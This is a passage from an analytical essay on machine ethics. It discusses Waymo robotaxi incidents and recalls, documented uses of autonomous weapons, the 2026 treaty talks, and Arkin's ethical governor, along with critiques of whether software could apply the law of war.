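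Perception hardly explains this collision, because another car hid the girl from the driverless car's cameras. NHTSA is examining whether the driverless car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Once the brakes are on, a car slowing at 7 metres per second squared needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 1.5 metres from 10 mph. At 10 mph the car might not have hit the girl at all, but some careful parents would also have driven down that street at 17 mph.

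Investigators could learn more by comparing the car's speed at drop-off time with its speed on the same street on a Sunday, with the same number of parked cars. If the car drives more slowly when children are likely to be there, the software responds to that likelihood before a child appears. If the speed is the same, either the software has no such response or its designers gave it too little weight. The investigation was still open when NHTSA and the safety board published these accounts, so it would be premature to call the collision a moral failure.

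### Closed lanes and police officers

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling the driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for passengers everywhere, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

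Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. In April and May, its cars had entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones 13 times. In Phoenix they drove past ramp closure signs, and near San Francisco they drove between traffic cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update in June improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one.

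Yet *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and is keeping them off freeways until it finds a better remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. But workers in a closed lane rely on drivers to stay out, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its good figures don't cover this danger.

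Waymo's explanation for the construction zones points to problems with perception and badly ordered rules. The patrol cars are a more interesting case. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody overtakes while others clear an obstruction ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one soon after moving to California. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind because it was clear from the swerving that the officers didn't want anyone to pass.

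Hogan had no rule for traffic breaks but worked out what the officers wanted, which Waymo's car apparently failed to do. A programmer could add a rule against overtaking police cars that weave with their lights on, and it would probably work. But Hogan argues that driving is full of improvised signals between people, so engineers will have to keep adding such rules for a long time.

The second November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision by a Waymo that had obeyed an officer and then lost sight of him. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), citing the company's filing, adds that the officer waved the car to a stop. Passing traffic then hid him, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle.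 Like the Cruise taxi, it acted as if a person who had disappeared from view was no longer there. Both cars needed to keep track of people after losing sight of them, which is a limited technical task. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, some within inches of pedestrians who were crossing lawfully. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents. Reports like these are one-sided, because nobody files a complaint when a driverless car handles a strange situation well. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week and probably handle many such situations well.

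### The four questions, answered for cars

Waymo's cars have functional morality on the low reading when they drive on ordinary streets, because they choose how to treat other people on the road and injure far fewer of them than human drivers do. Nobody has shown that the cars have it on the high reading.

A driverless car chooses between options that affect people's interests differently, such as how fast to pass a line of parked cars and how much room to leave a cyclist, and no person approves each choice. Remote assistants answer some of the car's queries, as in Austin, but they do not steer it through traffic.

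**Does it represent the morally relevant feature as such?** A research planner such as the Munich one does so in part, because it calculates the expected injury to each person. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cars in commercial use do. Waymo's recall reports describe its software in terms of priority vehicles, stop arms and construction zones, which are categories of traffic law. These categories usually coincide with what matters morally, but in the school bus cases they did not, and the cars put making way for a vehicle ahead of protecting the children. This suggests that the cars do not represent the morally relevant feature as such, although they may represent danger to a pedestrian well enough when they can see one.

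Driverless cars often change what they do in response to a visible person, even in cases their designers did not list. No engineer could have listed every street layout in which a pedestrian might appear, yet the cars had 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the benchmark. They do much worse when they have to infer what somebody wants, as with the officers in a traffic break, or remember a person who has gone out of sight.

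So far, ordinary safety engineering would mostly have done as well as functional morality. A computer never drinks, texts or falls asleep, which could account for much of the difference in injuries. Better tracking or a simple rule would probably have prevented most of the failures described here, and none of them involved a choice between two victims. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways, where the rules kept failing. This is the critics' strategy of restricting the setting, and it makes passengers' journeys slower.

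The best evidence against this answer is that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes after the company had changed its rules for both. If federal investigators find that each new incident had a new cause, that would support Wallach and Allen's view that designers cannot list the situations in advance. If they find that the same few faults in detection or remote assistance caused the incidents, the remedy is better engineering.

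## What do armed robots now decide for themselves?

A Waymo car that is unsure what it has detected can send a question to a remote assistant, but an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The US Defense Department adopted this definition of an autonomous weapon in 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a very similar one.

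The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that the weapon compares what its sensors detect, such as heat, shape or speed, with a target profile stored in advance. People therefore still decide what kind of thing to attack, but the software selects the specific target. The software can be simple. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons do not use AI and that many military drones are not autonomous.

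The operator of a remotely controlled drone picks the target and decides whether to fire. Some military software only recommends targets. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes press reports that two Israeli programs, Lavender and The Gospel, generated and ranked targets for a person to approve. The Israeli military rejects this account and says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Even if the reports are right, neither program is an autonomous weapon, because a person still approves the targets. But an officer who approves a long list without checking it leaves most of the selection to the software.

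The boundary between supervised and fully autonomous weapons is also blurred. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, discusses a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area. Its commander can switch it off, so he is arguably on the loop. The entry still counts the gun as fully autonomous because it selects and attacks targets by itself and reacts much faster than he can.

### Who decides what in each kind of weapon?

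| Weapon | What people decide | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | When to switch it on and what to protect | Which incoming objects to shoot down |
| Drone with target lock | Which object to attack | How to follow that object if contact fails |
| Loitering munition | Where it waits and, in many models, what it attacks | In some models, which object to attack |
| Self-targeting drone | Where to send it and which kinds of object to attack | Which object to attack |

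Missile defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome often have to react faster than a person could. They involve few moral choices when they work properly, since an incoming missile has nobody on board. A sentry gun may work in much the same way, but a civilian, such as a shepherd, could walk into its field of fire.

Some newer defences keep a small role for the operator. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian interceptor destroyed a Russian attack drone with 95 per cent of the process automated, leaving the operator one click. The percentage is little help in working out who decided to attack. The click was the decision if the operator looked at the target and could have refused, but only a formality if there was no time to look.

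A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears. An operator directs some of these weapons by video, while others can choose their own targets, so the name alone doesn't indicate whether a person made the choice. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, an interview with a Ukrainian minister, gives Russia's Lancet as an example. Ukrainian companies have raced to build equivalents, and increasingly give them software that lets them find and strike equipment without a person.

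Target lock is much more common. An operator chooses a target, and the software completes the attack even if jamming cuts the connection. Russia and Ukraine both use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It also said that a person decides whether to use AI guidance.

With target lock, the operator rather than the software chooses the target, but nobody can call off the attack once the connection is lost. Suppose an operator picks a military truck and loses the connection, and an ambulance then pulls up beside the truck. The operator's decision was reasonable when he made it, but he can no longer change it and may not know that he should.

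### What have investigators documented?

Libya was the first widely discussed case. In 2021 the United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones to pursue retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said some of these drones could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any of them had chosen its own target or killed anyone in the pursuit.

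A claim about Ukraine goes further but has less support. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose industry would profit from such weapons, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten fully autonomous drones to the front in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, pilots flying other drones later found that the ten had hit a truck and "a couple of soldiers". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such weapons. The article suggests that the test would be the first publicly reported use against people, but the Libyan report came out five years earlier.

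The best-documented case is from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and left its software to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

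The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and they sent no radio signals. Ukrainian officials said they could read the drones' onboard code, which showed what kinds of object the drones were supposed to recognise and attack.

This is fairly good evidence that no pilot was steering the drone, though most of it comes from one side in the war. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) adds that reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the three people. The drone missed the tanks, so we can only infer that it had chosen them as its target.

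Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such software killing civilians. She had been sceptical of earlier stories. She told Nover in an interview (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*) that people at the front had said they were still far from "real killer robots".

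In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cited a report by the news agency DPA that experts saw no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Some of the disagreement over whether such weapons are in use may be about what "fully autonomous" means. People chose the petrol station, so this drone doesn't qualify if the term covers only weapons that roam freely. But it does qualify under the American and Red Cross definitions if the Ukrainian findings are right, because nobody picked the object it attacked.

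People bear most of the blame for these deaths, since somebody decided to attack a petrol station in a city. But nothing in the published findings suggests that the software took account of the people sheltering nearby. According to the Slovenian news report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, residents now hang plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones will not recognise the shape. If this works, the software relies on a target's appearance, like the robot vacuum cleaner that avoids anything small and red.

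Ukraine has tested similar weapons. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country had carried out strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets, but had not mass-produced it. This seems to conflict with the government's official position. Nobody has reported deaths from those strikes.

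There is less evidence about other attacks. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can select targets, but "guidance" may mean only that a drone navigates by itself, so the report doesn't show that software chose what to hit. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Sudan and the Middle East, where the degree of human control varies.

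Demonstrations can also be misleading about how much the software decides. Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, and an American fighter pilot gave general instructions to an uncrewed jet whose software carried them out. These examples show that one person can direct more machines, or direct them in less detail, but neither shows software choosing whom to attack.

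### The moral choices in an attack

A weapon that chooses its own targets passes question 1 of the four-question test when people's lives depend on which ones it selects. Either the software then makes several moral choices that a soldier would otherwise make, or nobody makes them.

One judgment in choosing a target is whether a person is a fighter. A man carrying a long object across a field may have a rifle or a spade, and a woman in uniform may be a medic. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that when the American company Vals AI tested how leading AI systems marked targets in a generated image, they flagged civilians, medical staff and ambulances. The test is a warning about using general AI models to choose targets, but it doesn't measure how often specialised weapons make the same mistake.

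Soldiers may not lawfully attack even a correctly identified fighter if he has dropped his weapon and raised his hands, or if he is badly wounded and has stopped fighting. A weapon that recognises only uniforms would still attack him, because his uniform has not changed. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told the American broadcaster NPR that such systems do not understand context as people do and could easily misidentify a target.

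Even when a weapon identifies its target correctly, attacking at that moment can be wrong because of the danger to bystanders. A commander may accept a small risk to one passer-by to destroy a missile launcher, but not the likely deaths of thirty people in a queue beside it. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether software could ever make such judgements.

Another decision is whether to call off an attack that has already begun. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner points out that a drone pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, even from far away. He doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. But a weapon could break off an attack without feeling mercy if it followed a rule to turn away whenever an unexpected person appears, although it would first have to detect the person.

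Supporters of these weapons compare them with artillery shells and unguided bombs, which fall without any information about who is below. Some experts quoted by Kramer even think future weapons should have to carry AI so they can assess a target before striking. The argument has some force when the alternative is a shell, but much less when it is a drone whose pilot is watching the same pictures and can turn away.

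### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this without approving each strike. A commander might, for example, choose a stretch of empty sea and switch the weapon on for ten minutes. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that "appropriate" is too vague, especially where jamming cuts communications, and that the department should explain when a person may be out of the loop.

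On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

The department was also in dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Earlier in 2026, the department had pressed AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither American policy nor any treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so if a company agreed to every lawful use, its model could be used to choose targets.

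### What the Red Cross wants

The Red Cross proposes a treaty that would prohibit two categories of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. According to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, the two categories are unpredictable weapons and weapons designed or used to target people directly. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* explains that "unpredictable" covers weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control.

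This proposal would allow missile defences but ban a sentry gun aimed at people. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a harder case. If it was searching for propane tanks, it was not directly targeting people, so the second ban might not cover it. Whether the first ban covered it would depend on how well its users could foresee what it would hit. But existing law already forbids attacks on civilian objects, so attacking an ordinary petrol station was illegal whatever kind of weapon Russia used.

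### Why states disagree about a treaty

On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, which says it favours binding rules once conditions are ripe. In 2024, 166 states backed a General Assembly resolution that set up only informal consultations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the resolution went no further because the United States and a few others opposed a mandate for treaty talks.

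States that want a treaty argue that people must keep control over the use of force, and that general rules about protecting civilians do not establish how much a machine may decide. They also fear an arms race. The 2024 resolution mentions the danger that these weapons will make it easier to start or escalate wars and will reach armed groups. The UN human rights office has warned that criminal gangs could acquire them too. Some components are cheap consumer products, so this fear seems reasonable. Many supporters of a treaty worry that nobody will be held responsible for unlawful deaths.

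The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, says that letting such weapons kill would cross a "moral red line". His objection would still apply if better software made the weapons more accurate.

Opponents reply that the law of war already applies to every weapon. The United States prefers non-binding guidelines and proposed spending five years on them. Small Wars Journal's article argues that adversaries might ignore or evade a ban, and that the major powers also want to preserve their freedom of action and military advantage. In The Nightly's *Enter the killer robots*, Fedorov said that countries that possess the weapons "will be protected".

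Treaties on armed robots would be hard to enforce because a drone that follows a target chosen by its operator can have the same airframe and camera as one that chooses for itself. Inspectors might be able to tell them apart only from software in the wreckage, which another army could encrypt. This problem affects some treaties more than others. A ban on targeting people would be easier to check than a rule about the final choice of target, because a weapon that repeatedly hunted individuals would leave evidence of what it was looking for. Non-binding guidelines would be no easier to verify than a treaty.

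### What did the Geneva conference decide?

The main forum for these talks is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference approved only ten days of talks for 2022.

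In September 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. Seven countries, led by Brazil, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and nearly 100 supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

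The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and must then recommend its legal form. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement. The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate for binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down.

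Supporters of a treaty could also bypass the convention by negotiating in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, or by holding separate talks, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel voted in October against calling for negotiations.

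## Could a weapon judge for itself whether an attack is lawful?

Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons say the law of war already covers these weapons. If so, a person or a machine has to apply that law to each attack. Two of its rules matter most here. *Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, such as tanks and ammunition stores. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Soldiers sometimes break both rules, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually follow them better than soldiers do.

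### Why a machine might behave better than a soldier

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects robots to behave better than people in battle, though not perfectly. Soldiers commit crimes because they are frightened or frustrated, want revenge for dead friends, or enjoy the power to kill. Engineers have no reason to build any of these motives into a robot. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself. If it can't tell whether a man is armed, it can wait or move closer, while a soldier in the same position might shoot first.

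Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Software could combine data from many sensors without that bias, and a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command made a cruder version of the argument in 2005. *Warfare* recounts his prediction that robots would do a better job than people because robots are never hungry or afraid and don't care if the soldier beside them has just been shot.

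Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is an Army survey of American troops in Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. More than a third would allow torture in some circumstances, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

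| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* replied that troops with such attitudes had not acted on them. That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated somebody. The exact figures are less certain than the table suggests. An official report quoted by Time also gives 55 and 40 per cent for reporting a killing, but Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) put the soldiers' figure at 44 per cent in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training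 during combat deployment*. They divided by all 1,320 soldiers, so skipped answers may explain part of the difference.

Warner and his co-authors also found that soldiers' behaviour can improve quickly. Officers in one brigade in Iraq led 60- to 90-minute discussions of film clips about killing civilians, looting and reporting crimes. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers said that they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property. Three months afterwards, 5.0 per cent of 421 soldiers said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted, so some of the improvement may not be real. Even so, any comparison between robots and soldiers should use well-trained soldiers.

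Emotions also restrain soldiers. Arkin cites a wartime study of 400 American soldiers, which found that only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since doubted these figures, but if they are roughly right, reluctance to kill has saved many lives that the law did not protect. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is washing his socks, and a robot that followed only the law would do so, but some soldiers would let him live.

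Anger and fear don't explain every war crime. Arkin's list of reasons why civilians are killed includes ethnic cleansing, punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage. Governments and commanders often plan such crimes calmly, and a robot without emotions would carry them out unless its software prevented it. His argument therefore depends on software that restrains the robot even when its commander doesn't.

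### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's team designed such software and called its central part the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as an addition between the software that controls the robot and the parts that move and fire. It works as follows:

1. The control software proposes an attack.
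2. The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital". If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it does not attack.
3. The governor compares these statements with every active prohibition from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
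4. It checks whether at least one rule of engagement *obliges* the robot to attack this target. The robot does not carry out an attack that is merely allowed.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would destroy the target with little harm to civilians and their property. If every effective combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.
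6. If the attack has passed every check, the robot fires. Otherwise it carries on with its mission, and the operator receives a message naming the rule that blocked the attack.

A separate instruction requires the robot to hold its fire when enemies have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and to call friendly forces to take them prisoner.

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside the area where it was allowed to attack. The control software proposed an attack, as the team had set it to do for every identified enemy. The governor blocked it because the soldiers were in a cemetery, which counted as protected cultural property.

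In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected firing positions from which a bomb would have damaged either building. It then found a position that endangered only the people in the taxi, and permitted the attack.

The governor blocked the attack on the soldiers at the funeral because they were in a marked cemetery. If they had buried their comrade in a field not marked as a cemetery, this prohibition would not have applied. Only the estimate of civilian harm could then have stopped the attack, and only if the sensors had detected the dead man's relatives among the soldiers.

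### A number called guilt

The governor can underestimate the harm that an attack will do, so the team added a component modelled on guilt. After each attack, the robot compares its earlier estimate with the damage that it can detect or that people on the ground report. If the damage is much worse than estimated, a number called guilt goes up. When this number passes a set level, the robot's most destructive weapons switch off. When it reaches its maximum, all the weapons switch off, and the robot can only do work such as reconnaissance. The number never falls during a mission. Arkin and his co-authors say that the robot does not feel anything.

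In the simulated example, a robotic helicopter bombed an enemy unit, expecting no harm to civilians. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The software calculated

guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each civilian death counted as 1. The robot had underestimated both the deaths and the damage by one level, which added 50 for the deaths and 25 for the damage. The factor 0.75 reflected a mission of medium importance. The result was high enough to switch off the bombs, so the helicopter used missiles for its next attack. That attack also killed more civilians than expected, which raised the result to its maximum of 100 and switched off every weapon.

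The designers acknowledge that they chose these weights arbitrarily, but the structure of the formula matters. If the robot had correctly predicted the two deaths, and the target had been important enough to permit them, the deaths would have added at most 1.5. The robot could have made 66 such attacks and killed 132 civilians without reaching the maximum. On a mission of high importance the factor falls to 0.5, so even the unexpected deaths and damage would have added only 38.5.

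The number therefore mainly measures how wrong the robot's predictions were. It is useful as a circuit breaker, because a robot that keeps underestimating civilian deaths should stop firing. But expecting to kill two civilians doesn't usually remove nearly all of a person's guilt about killing them. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to add other emotions, such as compassion and remorse, to robots that look after children or old people.

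### The operator's checklist

Another component, the responsibility advisor, is meant to make clear who is responsible for the robot's attacks. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) explain that before a mission the operator has to confirm that he has been trained and knows the prohibitions. He then reads each rule that obliges the robot to use force on that mission, together with its justification, and ticks a box to accept it. The software can also show him similar past missions with ethicists' verdicts.

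Only a person can override a prohibition, and the operator has to accept responsibility for doing so. This weakens the case for robots without anger. An operator who has just lost a friend may override the governor out of the same anger that might lead a soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the robot's lack of anger would not protect anyone. The warning might make him think again, and the record would make it easier to prosecute him.

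Arkin's team demonstrated these components only in simulation, with invented figures for the weapons. They assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, and conceded that in most situations this was beyond the technology of the time. The governor has to be given facts such as whether a man is a fighter, whether he has surrendered or whether a building is a hospital. The simulations tested how the software uses these facts, but not whether a robot could obtain them in battle or how its decisions would compare with those of soldiers.

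### Could software tell who is a fighter?

Computer vision has improved a lot since Arkin's team did this work, but distinction requires more than recognising objects. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or repairing a water pipe. If he is a civilian burying a bomb for the enemy, he loses his legal protection from attack while he does it. An observer has to judge his intention from his tools, what he did earlier and what people usually do on that road.

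The roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of Arkin's main critics, argues that engineers have no definition of a civilian that they could translate into code. The treaties define civilians mostly as people who are not combatants, and leave the rest to common sense. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need a written definition, which weakens this objection somewhat. But it still needs examples that show the difference between civilians and combatants, and pictures of the two men digging might look identical.

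Highly accurate software can also mark more civilians than fighters as targets when most of the people in an area are civilians. Suppose software correctly classifies 99 per cent of fighters and 99 per cent of civilians. In a town of 10,000 people, 50 of them fighters, it would mark about 50 fighters and 100 civilians as targets, so two out of three people it marked would be civilians. On a stretch of the front with 950 fighters and 50 civilians, the same software would mark about 940 fighters and, on average, 0.5 civilians. Even if an army could justify using the software at the front, it could not justify using it in the town.

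Surrender is difficult in a different way, because its signs are ambiguous. A soldier who raises his arms may be signalling to a friend, and one who puts down his rifle may only be tying his boot. Some fighters fake surrender to lure an enemy closer. A robot can accept a doubtful surrender more safely than a human can, because if the surrender is false, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier. However, a small drone can't take a prisoner, so somebody has to reach the man before he picks up his rifle again.

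### Can a formula decide how many deaths are too many?

Proportionality compares civilian lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Suppose software estimates that an attack will kill two people in a neighbouring house. If the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a town, most military lawyers would probably consider the attack lawful. If only the target were changed, to an army truck full of blankets, the same two deaths would be excessive.

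The advantage can also change without any visible sign. The launcher matters much less if its crew has run out of missiles, and the truck matters more if it is carrying the only fuel for tomorrow's offensive. To account for this, the software would need information about both sides' plans as well as what its cameras detect.

Sharkey separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that will do the least harm, and Arkin's governor does this when it moves the bomb away from the hospital. The hard problem is to decide whether the military advantage justifies an attack at all. The prototype handled this with a table in which people had ranked targets from 1 to 5. At level 1 the robot could accept no civilian harm, at level 2 a little, and at level 5 a lot. The values were only examples, but with any such table the software looks up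 a judgement that a person made beforehand.

Lawyers assess an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Engineers could put thousands of cases to experienced commanders and train software to predict their answers. This is easier to justify than using public votes to decide whom a driverless car should hit, because the legal standard already refers to commanders' judgement. But the software would learn what commanders typically decide, which may not be what a reasonable commander would decide. If most of the commanders in the sample valued foreign civilians' lives too little, the software's predictions would reflect that bias.

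The philosopher Peter Asaro objects to the whole approach because, he argues, the law of war implicitly requires people to make these judgements, much as a fair trial requires a human judge. He isn't against moral software in general. According to Arkin and colleagues, he expected legal liability to push roboticists into building ethical systems.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that a commander does make the judgement, only earlier. He might decide that destroying any launcher in a certain valley this afternoon is worth a risk to one civilian, but not to ten. The software then only has to apply his limit. This works if the valley stays as he imagined it. Even if a column of refugees enters, the limit still protects them, provided the sensors detect them. But if the enemy agrees to a ceasefire while the weapon is out of contact, the limit would not stop the weapon from attacking,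 and the attack would be wrong even if it harmed no civilians.

### Is there a mathematical limit?

Some critics have looked for a proof that no machine could always do the right thing. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) base their proof on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for every program and every input.

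To prove this, suppose somebody has written such a checker. Somebody can then build it into a second program that runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is therefore wrong about at least one program.

Englert and his co-authors turn this into a moral choice. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch, and a robot has to decide whether to keep her in custody. It must do so if the software could ever send a train towards workers on the track, and otherwise it must release her. The robot has the complete code and there is exactly one right answer, but no program can find that answer for every piece of code she might have written. This remains true even if she guarantees that her software always finishes quickly, because the robot still has to find out whether any of infinitely many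 possible inputs would trigger the dangerous instruction.

In the military version, drones inspect the software of self-driving vehicles because terrorists may have manipulated it. The drones must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. The same proof shows that drones controlled by a computer program will sometimes decide wrongly or never reach a decision.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with most attacks. It concerns the worst case among infinitely many programs, and Englert and his co-authors accept that such cases may be rare and artificial. They also don't claim that a human inspector would do better. A drone that has to decide whether a man is holding a rifle is interpreting limited sensor data in a few seconds, not analysing someone else's code. It is far more likely to fail because of fog than because of the limits on computation that Turing proved.

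Engineers can still prove that a *particular* program obeys a particular rule. The same paper recommends that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checked proof that their software meets its specification. For a governor, such a proof could establish that the robot never fires when its software records the statement "the target is near a hospital" as true, but not that the software will record this whenever a hospital is nearby.

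The argument refutes the claim that a weapon could *always* act rightly, but Arkin claims only that robots could do better than soldiers. More practically, Englert and colleagues predict that the most powerful users of autonomous weapons will want to test the limits of the law, and may even excuse a crime as a mathematically unavoidable error. An ethical governor restrains an army only if the army chooses to install it and leaves it switched on.

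### Would a language model do better?

A language model could avoid one weakness of the governor, because it doesn't need a fixed list of statements. Given a description of armed men burying a friend in a field, it might count the likely presence of relatives as a reason to wait, even though nobody had marked the field as a cemetery. It could also produce an explanation in words that a military lawyer could check.

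The model would still depend on the description it was given. If the sensors missed the children standing behind the men, perfect knowledge of the law would not help. The Vals AI test, in which leading systems marked civilians as targets, is a warning about this step.

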